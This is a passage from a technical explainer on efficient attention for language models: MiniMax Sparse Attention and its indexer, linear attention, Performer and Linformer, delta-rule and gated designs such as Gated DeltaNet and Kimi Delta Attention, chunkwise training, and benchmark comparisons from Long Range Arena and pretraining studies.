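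Unlike MoBA and NSA, which go back to the original tokens after choosing a block, DeepSeek-V4 discards the original keys and values once they leave the window. A layer can then no longer separate details that were averaged together, but the cache shrinks as well as the computation. At a million tokens, *DeepSeek-V4* reports a cache 10% the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's.

### MiniMax Sparse Attention step by step

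MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA), the design of Lai and colleagues at the Chinese company MiniMax, selects blocks but scores every token. It builds on grouped-query attention, and their test model has 64 query heads in four groups of 16. A layer works as follows:

1. Two additional matrices turn each token's vector into four index queries, one per group, and one index key that all the groups share.
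2. For each group, the indexer takes the dot product of the current token's index query with the index key of every token up to and including the current one.
3. The indexer divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and gives each block the highest score of any token in it.
4. It selects the 16 blocks with the highest scores. The block that contains the current token always takes one of the 16 places.
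5. The 16 query heads in the group apply ordinary softmax attention to the tokens in those blocks, at most $16 \times 128 = 2{,}048$.

A text of 1,048,576 tokens has 8,192 blocks, so each group attends to about 0.2% of it. With the maximum, one well-matched token is enough to select its block, while in an average it would count for only 1/128. The four groups can also choose different blocks. The fixed budget is still a limitation when the relevant information is spread across many blocks, such as when the model must count how often a character appears in a novel. If the mentions fall in several hundred blocks, a group can attend to only 16 of them in any one layer.

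Next-token prediction can't train this indexer directly. The indexer affects the output only through the list of blocks it selects, and a small change in a score usually leaves that list unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. When the list does change, the output jumps, which provides no usable gradient either.

Lai and colleagues instead train the indexer to imitate the attention it serves. They apply a softmax to the index scores, which gives a distribution $P^{\text{idx}}$ over the selected tokens, and average the attention weights of the 16 heads in the group to get a target distribution $P$. The additional loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

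$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P^{\text{idx}}) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{P^{\text{idx}}_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions match. DSA trains its indexer in much the same way. Lai and colleagues also tried a method similar to NSA's, in which the indexer produces its own output and can therefore be trained through next-token prediction. In a pilot model with 10 billion parameters, this worked on short texts but retrieved information poorly from long ones.

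The additional loss should update only the indexer. When Lai and colleagues let its gradients reach the rest of the model, training sometimes diverged within a few hundred steps. With a smaller weight on the loss, training was stable, but scores on short texts slowly fell. They attribute this to the model simplifying its attention to make it easier for the indexer to imitate.

Training also starts with a warm-up phase of full attention, in which the indexer learns from the attention weights on all earlier tokens. Without this phase, the main attention would learn from irrelevant blocks, because a new indexer selects almost at random. After the warm-up, the loss covers only the selected tokens, so it can't measure the error when the indexer wrongly leaves out a block.

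### What MSA saves, and why the cost stays quadratic

For a text of $N$ tokens, Lai and colleagues count the attention operations in one layer as

$$F_{\text{full}} = 2H_q d_h N^2, \qquad F_{\text{MSA}} = H_{kv}\, d_{\text{idx}} N^2 + 4 H_q d_h N k B$$

There are $H_q = 64$ query heads of length $d_h = 128$, $H_{kv} = 4$ key-value heads, and $k = 16$ selected blocks of $B = 128$ tokens. The first term of $F_{\text{MSA}}$ is the indexer, and the second is the attention to the selected tokens. Both formulas skip the pairs that the causal mask hides. The length of an index query, $d_{\text{idx}}$, is 128 in the configuration file that MiniMax published for M3, a released model with the same arrangement of heads. Putting in these numbers gives

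$$F_{\text{full}} = 16{,}384\,N^2, \qquad F_{\text{MSA}} = 512\,N^2 + 67{,}108{,}864\,N$$

$$\frac{F_{\text{full}}}{F_{\text{MSA}}} = \frac{32}{1 + 131{,}072/N}$$

| Text length $N$ | Full attention, operations per token | MSA indexer | MSA attention to selected tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 134 million | 4 million | 67 million | 1.9 times |
| 131,072 | 2.1 billion | 67 million | 67 million | 16 times |
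| 1,048,576 | 17.2 billion | 537 million | 67 million | 28.4 times |
| 10,485,760 | 172 billion | 5.4 billion | 67 million | 31.6 times |

The reduction in attention operations at about a million tokens matches the published figure of 28.4, which supports the value of 128 for the index length. The indexer accounts for 89% of MSA's attention operations at a million tokens. Attending to the selected tokens takes a fixed number of operations per token, but the indexer still compares each token with every earlier one, so MSA's total operations grow with $N^2$. The reduction can't exceed $16{,}384/512 = 32$ times, however long the text. A factor of 16 comes from using 4 heads in the indexer instead of 64, and a factor of 2 comes from computing only scores, without the weighted sum of values.

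The saving for a whole model can be much smaller. M3's configuration file turns sparse attention off in the first 3 of its 60 layers. If those layers use full attention with the same heads, they need more attention operations at a million tokens than the other 57 combined, and the saving across all layers is about 12-fold. In its launch announcement, MiniMax reports a 20-fold saving in compute per token at that length, but this is relative to the company's previous model.

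MSA also has a limit on how much it can speed up generation, where reading memory takes most of the time. For every earlier token, full attention with these heads reads four keys and four values of length 128, or 1,024 numbers per layer. MSA reads one index key of 128 numbers for every earlier token, plus the keys and values of the selected tokens. If the index keys use the same number format as the other keys and values, MSA reduces the reading by a factor of 7.9 at 1,048,576 tokens, and by no more than 8 at any length. This is close to the measured speedup of 7.6 times. The cache grows by an eighth, because the model stores the index keys and still has to keep every key and value in case a later token selects them.

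Scanning takes most of the computation on long texts, so researchers are trying to reduce it. DSA runs its indexer with 8-bit numbers and DeepSeek-V4 with 4-bit numbers, so each indexer operation takes less compute than the operation counts suggest. *LatentIndex* (2026) shares indexing between layers. In a test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the 27 layers form nine groups of three, and each layer still selects its own tokens. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, the model specifies which parts of the context it needs, and the indexer scans only those.

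Another way to avoid the indexer's mistakes is to compute every score exactly, but this saves much less computation. *MassAlloc Attention* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this, then skips the remaining work for groups of tokens whose weights turn out to be negligible. The scores make up half of the operations in a forward pass, so skipping everything else would at most halve the matrix arithmetic. Because the method also avoids some exponentials and memory reads, its measured forward pass at 128,000 tokens was 2.2 times as fast as full attention's.

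### Adding sparsity to a finished model

All of these methods can be used during training. Other methods start with a model already trained with full attention and skip tokens only when it runs. H2O, for example, deletes keys and values that have received little attention so far, while Quest keeps them all but reads only the pages of the cache that seem relevant to the current query. MInference skips some of the attention computation while the model reads a prompt. These methods are easy to try because they need no retraining, but the model hasn't been trained to handle missing tokens.

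Yuan and colleagues cite a measurement in which the top 20% of attention covered only 70% of the total attention scores, so keeping only a few tokens can remove much of what an already trained model relies on. Deleting tokens is especially risky when a question comes at the end of a long document, because a passage that received little attention earlier may contain the answer. The savings can also be smaller than they appear. H2O speeds up generation but not the reading of the prompt, while MInference speeds up only the reading of the prompt. In Quest, each head selects its own part of the cache, but with grouped-query attention the chip has to load everything that any head in the group selected. If 16 heads each selected 2,048 tokens with no overlap, it would load 32,768.

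Developers can also convert a full-attention model to sparse attention and continue training it so that it adapts to attending only to selected tokens. For V3.2, DeepSeek first trained only the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens, then trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 944 billion. Lai and colleagues compared an early switch with a late one in 109-billion-parameter models trained on 3 trillion tokens. One model switched to sparse attention after 40 billion tokens, the other after 2.64 trillion, or 88% of its training. The late switch tests whether a model can change to sparse attention and keep its abilities, but not how well sparse attention works throughout training. It also saves little training compute.

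## Linear attention: replacing the token list with a fixed-size memory

Most sparse designs still store something for every earlier token so that later queries can use it. Linear attention instead adds each token to a fixed-size matrix called the state, then discards the token's key and value. The computation and memory needed for each new token therefore don't grow with the length of the text.

### From a list of tokens to a state

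Full attention has to keep every key because it takes the exponential of a query and key multiplied together, and it can't do that until it has the query. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced $\exp(q \cdot k/\sqrt{d_k})$ with $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a function that turns a vector into a list of positive numbers. The output for token $t$ becomes

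$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i \le t} \big(\phi(q_t) \cdot \phi(k_i)\big)\, v_i}{\sum_{i \le t} \phi(q_t) \cdot \phi(k_i)}$$

The same $\phi(q_t)$ appears in every term of both sums, so it can move outside them:

$$o_t = \frac{S_t^\top \phi(q_t)}{z_t \cdot \phi(q_t)}, \qquad S_t = \sum_{i \le t} \phi(k_i)\, v_i^\top, \qquad z_t = \sum_{i \le t} \phi(k_i)$$

Neither $S_t$ nor $z_t$ depends on the query. The layer can therefore build them up as it reads, without going back to earlier tokens:

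$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)\, v_t^\top, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)$$

The product $\phi(k_t)\, v_t^\top$ is a matrix of every number in $\phi(k_t)$ multiplied by every number in $v_t$. If keys and values have 128 numbers each and $\phi$ keeps that length, each head's state is a 128 by 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers. Writing a token into the state takes about 33,000 operations, and so does reading from it. A full-attention head needs 512 operations for each visible token, so it does less work than a linear-attention head below 128 tokens and about 7,800 times as much at a million. In a model of GPT-3's shape, the states would take up 302 megabytes in total at two bytes per number, as much as the key-value cache of 64 tokens.

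The difficulty is choosing $\phi$. Katharopoulos and colleagues used a function that turns each number $x$ into $x + 1$ if it is positive and $e^x$ otherwise. This makes attention much less selective. Suppose queries and keys have one dimension, the query is 1, one key is 5 and a thousand others are 0. The softmax gives the token with key 5 148 times as much weight as any other, or 13% of the total. With this $\phi$, that token gets 6 times as much weight as any other, or 0.6% of the total.

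No finite $\phi$ reproduces the softmax exactly. Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, expanded the exponential into its Taylor series, $1 + x + x^2/2 + x^3/6 + \dots$, and showed that each term amounts to a linear-attention layer with its own state. The term in $x$ is the simplest form of linear attention, which uses the plain product $q \cdot k$. The later terms capture interactions between several dimensions of the query and key, but their states quickly become too large. With keys of length 128, the state has 16,384 rows for the squared term and about 2.1 million for the cubed term.

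### Performer and Linformer

Performer, the linear-attention model that Tay and colleagues enlarged in their 2022 study, approximates the softmax with random numbers. Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, started from an exact identity:

$$\exp(q \cdot k) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\omega \cdot q - \tfrac{\|q\|^2}{2}\right)\exp\!\left(\omega \cdot k - \tfrac{\|k\|^2}{2}\right)\right]$$

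Here $\omega$ is a vector of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and $\mathbb{E}_\omega$ is the average over all such vectors. (The model rescales the queries and keys beforehand to account for the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$.) Performer draws $m$ random vectors, and $\phi(x)$ is the list of the $m$ numbers $\exp(\omega_j \cdot x - \|x\|^2/2)/\sqrt{m}$. The product $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$ is the average of $m$ noisy estimates of the softmax score.

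A known alternative replaced the exponentials, which are always positive, with sines and cosines, which can be negative. Its estimates were so noisy for irrelevant tokens, whose true scores are close to zero, that the sum in the denominator could become negative, and training failed or gave poor models. Choromanski and colleagues further reduced the error of the exponential method by making the random vectors perpendicular to one another. On a dataset of long books, they also had to redraw the vectors periodically to match an ordinary transformer.

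The approximation works worst where attention is most selective. For independent random vectors, the error formula in the Performer paper gives a typical error, relative to the true score, of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\exp(\|q+k\|^2) - 1}{m}}$$

When the query and key are identical and $m = 256$, the typical error is 46% of the true score at $q \cdot k = 1$ and about 1,400 times the true score at $q \cdot k = 5$. The error is so large at $q \cdot k = 5$ because most estimates are far too low and a rare one is far too high. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), a review, also concludes that the random projections blur sharply peaked attention.

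Choromanski and colleagues also tested a version that uses ReLU instead of exponentials and doesn't approximate the softmax. In 36-layer models of protein sequences, it was more accurate than both the softmax approximation and an ordinary transformer. So $\phi$ can work well without approximating the softmax, and most later designs don't approximate it.

Wang, Li and colleagues at Facebook AI (2020) took a different approach to linear attention in *Linformer*. They found that a few patterns account for most of the content of the attention weights in trained models, so they kept the softmax and shortened the list of tokens. A learned matrix combines the $n$ keys into a fixed number of mixed keys, such as 256, and another does the same for the values. Each query attends only to the mixed keys, so computation grows linearly with $n$.

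This is awkward for a model that writes from left to right, because each mixed key combines tokens from the whole text, including those after the current one, and the causal mask can't separate them. A left-to-right version would need a different set of mixed keys for every position. The learned matrices also have one column per position, so they work only up to a fixed maximum length. Wang and colleagues trained Linformer to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, and Choromanski and colleagues included it only in comparisons of that kind.

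### Overlapping keys and the delta rule

If new entries are only added to the state, they eventually interfere with each other. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, traced the problem to overlapping keys. Reading the state with a key returns that key's value plus a share of every other value, in proportion to how closely their keys align with it. Only perpendicular keys avoid this, and a 128-dimensional space can hold at most 128 of them.

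Two keys in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Many later designs drop $\phi$ and the denominator, which leaves $S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ and $o_t = S_t^\top q_t$. Let the keys be $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. Let their values be the single numbers 10 and 20. The state is then

$$S = 10 \times (1, 0) + 20 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (22, 16)$$

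Reading with $k_1$ gives 22 instead of 10 because it also picks up 0.6 times the other value. For the same reason, reading with $k_2$ gives 26 instead of 20. Putting the denominator back turns these sums into averages of 13.75 and 16.25, which still mix the two values.

The interference grows with the length of the text. If 128-dimensional keys pointed in random directions, two of them would typically overlap by about 0.09. The combined interference would be about as large as the value being retrieved after 128 tokens and eight times as large after 8,192. Training can produce better keys than random ones, but it can't make thousands of them perpendicular to one another.

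Schlag and colleagues proposed checking what the state already returns for a key before writing to it. This is the delta rule, which engineers have used to train simple networks since 1960:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1}^\top k_t\right)^\top$$

The term $S_{t-1}^\top k_t$ is the value that the state currently returns for the new key. The layer subtracts it from the new value and writes only the difference. The write strength $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token, sets how much of the difference to write.

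In the example, with $\beta_t = 1$, the state after the first token is $(10, 0)$. Reading it with $k_2$ gives 6, so the layer adds only the missing 14:

$$S = (10, 0) + 14 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (18.4, 11.2)$$

Reading with $k_2$ now gives exactly 20. Reading with $k_1$ gives 18.4, which is closer to 10 than the additive rule's 22 but still wrong. The delta rule ensures that the newest value is read back exactly, but it can disturb older ones. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) points out that the overlap between keys controls this interference under both rules. If the two tokens kept alternating, each round would shrink the remaining error to 36% of its previous size, and the state would settle at $(10, 17.5)$, which returns both values correctly.

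The advantage is clearest when a fact changes. If a text links a key to 10 and later to 20, the additive state returns 30, or 15 with the denominator. The delta rule returns 20 at full write strength.

Both rules are also steps of gradient descent, the method used to train the model. The delta rule takes one step to reduce the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\|S^\top k_t - v_t\|^2$. The additive rule takes one to increase the dot product of $S^\top k_t$ and $v_t$. This dot product has no upper limit, so the state can keep growing.

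### Decay and gates

Another way to limit interference is to let old entries fade. The simplest method multiplies the whole state by a number slightly below 1 before adding each token. If that number is 0.99, an entry loses half its weight every 69 tokens, and after 1,000 tokens about 0.004% is left. Later designs compute the decay from the text, so the model can learn when to forget.

| Design | Update of the state | How the state decays |
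|---|---|---|
| RetNet, Lightning Attention | $S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ | At a fixed rate for each head |
| Mamba-2 | $S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ | At one rate per head, which depends on the token |
| Gated linear attention | $S_t = \mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\, S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$ | At a separate rate for each row, which depends on the token |
| mLSTM | $S_t = f_t S_{t-1} + i_t\, k_t v_t^\top$ | At one rate per head, which depends on the token |
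| Gated DeltaNet | $S_t = \alpha_t \left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ | At one rate per head, which depends on the token |
| Kimi Delta Attention | $S_t = \left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) \mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ | At a separate rate for each row, which depends on the token |

RetNet and Lightning Attention use a fixed decay rate $\gamma$, so a head forgets an important name as quickly as a comma. Different heads can have different rates, so some retain information longer than others, but no head can adjust its rate to the text.

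Mamba-2 computes its decay $\alpha_t$ from the current token. A head can keep $\alpha_t$ near 1 while processing text worth remembering and drop it toward 0 when a new document begins, which clears the state. (Mamba-2 also scales each new entry, which the table leaves out.) Gated linear attention, or GLA, computes a separate decay rate for each dimension of the key. The matrix $\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)$ has these rates on its diagonal and multiplies each row of the state by its own rate, so the model can forget some kinds of information and keep others.

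mLSTM is the matrix memory in xLSTM, the design that Beck and colleagues compared with transformers. It has a forget gate $f_t$ for the old state and a separate input gate $i_t$ for the new entry. The input gate is an exponential, so an important token can enter the state with far more weight than the tokens before it. To keep the output from growing out of control, mLSTM maintains a running sum of keys, $n_t = f_t n_{t-1} + i_t k_t$, and divides each reading by $|n_t \cdot q_t|$ or 1, whichever is larger.

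None of these four designs can correct a single entry. To remove one outdated value, a head has to fade everything stored in the same rows, and usually the entire state. The delta rule can replace individual entries, but without decay it keeps outdated ones until a similar key arrives.

### Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention

Gated DeltaNet combines decay with the delta rule. The factor $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ in its formula is the correction step written another way. It removes a share $\beta_t$ of what the state holds for the current key, and the last term writes the new value with the same strength. Because $\alpha_t$ multiplies the whole old state, a head can also clear the whole state at once.

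Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each row of the state its own decay rate, as GLA does. If all the rates in a head are equal, KDA is the same as Gated DeltaNet. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, introduced KDA. Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 uses it in 69 of 93 layers, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*.

In the earlier example, suppose a KDA layer has the state $(18.4, 11.2)$ and a new token arrives with key $(1, 0)$, value 30, write strength 0.5 and decay rates of 0.5 and 1. The layer first applies the decay, which halves only the first row and gives $(9.2, 11.2)$. Reading with the new key then returns 9.2, which is 20.8 less than the new value. The layer adds half of that difference, 10.4, to the first row, and the state becomes $(19.6, 11.2)$. Gated DeltaNet with a decay of 0.5 would also have halved the second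 row, to 5.6, even though the new token's key is zero in that row.

The keys need a fixed length for this to be stable. The correction step multiplies the part of the state that lies along the current key by $1 - \beta_t \|k_t\|^2$. For a key of length 1, this factor is between 0 and 1, so the step can only shrink that part. For a key of length 2 and a write strength $\beta_t$ of 1, the factor would be −3, and repeated updates could make the state grow without limit. KDA therefore scales every query and key to length 1. It also mixes each token's query, key and value with those of the few tokens before it, which helps the layer pick up local patterns.

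*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on an 80-billion-parameter model, measures the effect of the separate decay rates. In test models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The drop in loss is half the advantage Merrill and colleagues predicted for their hybrid over a transformer at $10^{22}$ operations, although the two studies used different data.

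KDA still uses a single number, $\beta_t$, to set how strongly it erases the old value and writes the new one. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) uses one list of strengths for erasing and another for writing. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, it did better overall than Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet, KDA and Mamba-3, with the clearest gains in finding facts in long texts.

### Training in chunks

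The update formulas process tokens one after another, which suits generation but wastes a chip's capacity in training. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying large matrices, and these updates consist of many small operations that must run in order. *Efficient Transformers*, a 2020 survey, noted that this could make left-to-right training of Performer and similar models several times slower than training an ordinary transformer.

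Chunkwise training avoids most of the waiting. The software divides the text into chunks of, for example, 64 tokens and passes the state from one chunk to the next. Within a chunk, it compares tokens directly, as full attention does but without the softmax. For the additive rule, the outputs $O$ of a chunk and the state at its end are

$$O = Q\, S_{\text{in}} + \left(QK^\top \odot M\right) V, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = S_{\text{in}} + K^\top V$$

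The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ have one row for each token in the chunk. $M$ is the causal mask, which has a 1 where the row's token may use the column's token and a 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The first term of $O$ uses the state to account for all tokens before the chunk, and the second accounts for the tokens inside it. The result matches that of the step-by-step update, apart from rounding.

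With chunks of 64 tokens and heads of length 128, this takes about 50% more operations than updating the state token by token. But nearly all of them are now matrix multiplications, and a text of 8,192 tokens needs 128 consecutive steps instead of 8,192. The number of operations per token still doesn't depend on the length of the text.

The delta rule is harder to handle this way, because each correction depends on the corrections before it. If $u_r$ is the amount the layer writes for token $r$ of a chunk, then

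$$u_r = \beta_r \left( v_r - S_{\text{in}}^\top k_r - \sum_{i<r} (k_i \cdot k_r)\, u_i \right)$$

In the two-key example, $u_1 = 10$ and $u_2 = 20 - 0.6 \times 10 = 14$, as before. For a whole chunk, these formulas form a system of linear equations, which the software can solve for all tokens at once by inverting one small triangular matrix. It then uses the results in place of $V$ in the chunk formulas. Yang and colleagues published an efficient algorithm of this kind in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024). *MDN* (2026), a later study of delta-rule models, reports that the rule had been hard to compute efficiently until then, even though it was known to recall associations better.

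Separate decay rates add a numerical problem. The chunk formulas divide by the decay accumulated so far, and a row that halves at every token shrinks by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{19}$ over 64 tokens, far beyond the range of the 16-bit numbers that chips multiply fastest. To handle this, GLA splits chunks into smaller ones and does part of the work at higher precision, which is slow. KDA needs fewer of these steps because its correction uses the same key for reading and erasing. Zhang and colleagues report that this makes it about twice as fast as a more general formula that allows different keys.

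Processing tokens in chunks doesn't help when the model generates text, since it produces only one token at a time. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), an article by a chip-industry research firm, counts about $7d_k^2$ operations and $8d_k^2$ bytes of memory traffic for each KDA head and token. For heads of length 128, that is 115,000 operations and 131 kilobytes. The chip still spends most of its time moving data, as it does with full attention, but the amount doesn't grow with the length of the text. At a million tokens, a full-attention head with its own keys and values would read 512 megabytes for each new token.

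A fixed state is harder to reuse across requests than a key-value cache. When two requests begin with the same text, a server can reuse the part of the cache that covers that text and ignore the rest. It can't cut back a state, because the state has already merged the later tokens with the earlier ones. SemiAnalysis describes a workaround in the serving software vLLM, which saves a copy of the state every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. Because of these copies, memory use in a real service still grows with the length of the text, though slowly.

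### What the 2020 designs can reveal about the newer ones

Performer and KDA are both forms of linear attention, but they share little beyond a fixed-size state. Performer's standard version approximates the softmax with random features, adds every token with the same rule, and never forgets or corrects what it has stored. KDA doesn't approximate the softmax. It computes from the text what to forget, how strongly to write and what to correct, and it trains efficiently on long texts. Performer's weak scaling in 2022 is therefore evidence about an additive memory with a poor substitute for the softmax, and it doesn't establish how KDA or Gated DeltaNet behaves in a large model.

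Zhang and colleagues agree that linear attention long lagged behind softmax attention, even on short texts, and credit decay, gates and the delta rule with closing most of the gap. They tested three of the newer designs, KDA, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, on artificial tasks: reversing a sequence, looking up values by key, and tracking the contents of 64 stacks. The models had two layers and processed sequences of 256 to 2,048 tokens. KDA was the most accurate on all three tasks as sequences grew longer, and it learned the first two much faster than Gated DeltaNet. Mamba-2, which has decay but no delta rule, failed all three tasks in this setup.

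Good results for one design don't automatically apply to another either. The xLSTM models that Beck and colleagues scaled to 7 billion parameters use gates without the delta rule, so their good scaling isn't direct evidence that KDA scales well. Kimi K3 combines KDA with layers of full attention, so we can't tell from its performance how well KDA would work alone. But a limit on how much a fixed-size state can hold applies to every design in this family.

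## Early tests at small size and the 2022 scaling study

Sparse and linear attention did well in the first tests, from 2019 to 2021, but the models were small and most of the tests had little in common with how a large language model learns. A 2022 scaling study found that one linear-attention design, Performer, did much worse than full attention and fell further behind as it grew. The claim that such substitutes lag at the size of GPT-3 extends this result to a model with 237 times as many parameters.

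### Sparse Transformer, BigBird and Performer

Child, Gray and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, compared their sparse patterns with full attention. For text, they used Enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of Wikipedia, and predicted each byte from up to 12,288 earlier ones. For images, they used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and predicted 3,072 bytes per image. They measured loss in bits per byte, the usual loss with a base-2 logarithm.

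| Attention | Text, bits per byte | Text, training speed | Images, bits per byte | Images, training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | 1 | 2.82 | 1 |
| Sparse, strided | 1.13 | 3.7 times | 2.80 | 1.4 times |
| Sparse, fixed | 0.99 | 2.4 times | 2.85 | 1.1 times |

The strided pattern attends to positions at regular intervals. This suits images, where the stride can line up with the rows of pixels, but it suits text less well because the distance between two words is a weak predictor of whether one matters to the other. The fixed pattern divides the text into blocks. Each position attends to its own block and to a few set positions in every earlier block, which the model learns to use as summaries of what came before.

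On text, the fixed pattern slightly outperformed full attention. A 95-million-parameter model with this pattern matched the best published result of a 277-million-parameter Transformer-XL, a transformer that carries information over from earlier segments of text. But the pattern was only mildly sparse, because with 32 summary positions in each block of 128, a head could still attend to about a quarter of a long text.

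The training conditions also differed from those of a large language model. The text models made 80 passes over 90 million bytes, with 40% dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) to limit memorization. With so little data, restricting attention may help just because it makes memorizing harder. Child and colleagues thought the lower loss might come from a useful bias in the sparse patterns or from a problem in optimizing full attention, but their experiments couldn't separate the two.

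Distant text also contributed little to the score. Raising the minimum context from 6,144 to 12,160 bytes lowered the loss from 0.9952 to 0.9908, a drop of 0.4%. A model could therefore fail to use most of the distant information and still score well on this test.

Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) reported in *Big Bird* that BigBird's sparse attention could handle texts up to eight times as long as was previously possible on similar hardware. They attributed large gains in question answering and summarization to this longer context. This is good evidence that reading more of a document helps, but not that sparse attention is as good as full attention when both can read the whole document. They also proved that BigBird can approximate any function on sequences, as full attention can, but the proof doesn't establish how much training or how many parameters the model would need.

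Choromanski and colleagues reported that Performer was competitive at predicting pixels, text and protein sequences. By the end of 2020, several substitutes for full attention had similar results, but these were hard to compare because the tests used different datasets and baselines.

### Long Range Arena

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020), in *Long Range Arena*, built a common set of tests and ran ten substitutes and a standard transformer on it. The six tasks all ask the model to classify a long sequence:

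- **ListOps:** Work out the value of nested operations such as the maximum or median of a list. The answer is a digit from 0 to 9.
- **Text:** Decide whether a film review is positive or negative, reading it one character at a time.
- **Retrieval:** Decide whether one scientific paper cites another, again from characters.
- **Image:** Name the object in a small gray picture, which the model receives as a single line of pixels.
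- **Pathfinder:** Decide whether a dashed line connects two dots in a picture.
- **Path-X:** Do the same with a picture that has 16 times as many pixels.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 10% on ListOps and Image and 50% on the others.

| Task | Longest input | Transformer | BigBird | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 2,000 | 36.4 | 36.1 | 18.0 |
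| Text | 4,000 | 64.3 | 64.0 | 65.4 |
| Retrieval | 8,000 | 57.5 | 59.3 | 53.8 |
| Image | 1,024 | 42.4 | 40.8 | 42.8 |
| Pathfinder | 1,024 | 71.4 | 74.9 | 77.1 |
| Path-X | 16,384 | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Average without Path-X | | 54.4 | 55.0 | 51.4 |

BigBird had the best average. Performer, a linear-attention model, gave up little accuracy in these tests for a large saving in time and memory. Its average was 3 points below the transformer's, entirely because of ListOps. On the other four tasks it averaged 59.8, compared with 58.9 for the transformer. It was also the fastest model. On texts of 4,000 characters, it trained 5.7 times as fast as the transformer and used 1.06 gigabytes of memory per chip instead of 9.48.

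But the models were tiny. The largest had six layers of width 512, or about 19 million parameters in its layers by the $12d^2$ rule, and those for the Retrieval task had fewer than 1 million. Each design was tested at only one size per task, so the results don't show how performance changes with size. Tay and colleagues used largely the same settings for every design and warned that more tuning could change the ranking.

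The models weren't pretrained either. They started from random numbers and learned each task only from its labeled examples. Tay and colleagues skipped pretraining because it is expensive and had made it hard to tell how much of a published result came from the architecture. As a result, scores depended heavily on how well a model generalized from a small dataset. On the Image task, Linformer was correct on 97% of its training pictures and 39% of new ones. The ten substitutes and the transformer all scored between 38% and 44% on new pictures. The way pixels entered the model mattered far more than the type of attention. Adding a small convolutional network to process the pixels first, which the benchmark's rules didn't allow, raised the transformer's score from 42% to 75%.

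### How pretraining changed the results

Large language models learn most of what they know from pretraining, so a comparison without it can be misleading. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) repeated the transformer's Long Range Arena tests, but pretrained the model to predict hidden or upcoming parts of the task's own sequences before teaching it to classify. They kept the model sizes the same and added no data.

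The transformer's average over all six tasks rose from 53.7 (counting Path-X as 50) to more than 81. Its ListOps score rose from 36 to about 60, and its Path-X accuracy rose from chance to 88%. For Path-X, however, Amos and colleagues saved computation by restricting attention to blocks of 4,096 pixels and their neighbors, so that result is for a sparse form of attention.

S4, a recurrent relative of linear attention that preceded Mamba, had scored 86.1 without pretraining, more than 30 points above the original transformer result. Researchers had often cited gaps like this as a reason to replace attention. But a larger transformer with a newer method of encoding position scored 74.3 without pretraining and 86.2 with it, while S4 with the same pretraining scored 86.8. Nearly all of S4's apparent advantage had come from how the transformer was trained and configured. Pretraining takes additional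 computation, but Amos and colleagues found significant gains from it even when they gave both training methods the same amount.

They did not pretrain Performer or the other substitutes from the 2020 comparison. Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta had already pretrained eight designs for *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks* (2021). They first retuned each design on the three text tasks of Long Range Arena, and the differences in score almost disappeared. Average scores ranged from 59.3 to 61.7, with Performer at 61.0.

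They then pretrained the same eight designs on about 105 billion tokens of mostly long documents. Apart from the attention, the models had the architecture of RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters. They learned to fill in hidden words in texts of 4,096 tokens. The table shows five of the eight. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. TriviaQA is a set of questions about long documents, and the score measures how well the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

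| Attention | Long Range Arena, three text tasks | Perplexity after pretraining | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local blocks | 61.4 | 3.39 | 72.9 |
| Sliding window | 61.6 | 3.47 | 70.7 |
| Reformer | 60.3 | 3.63 | 67.5 |
| Linformer | 59.3 | 4.14 | 65.2 |
| Performer | 61.0 | 5.58 | 31.9 |

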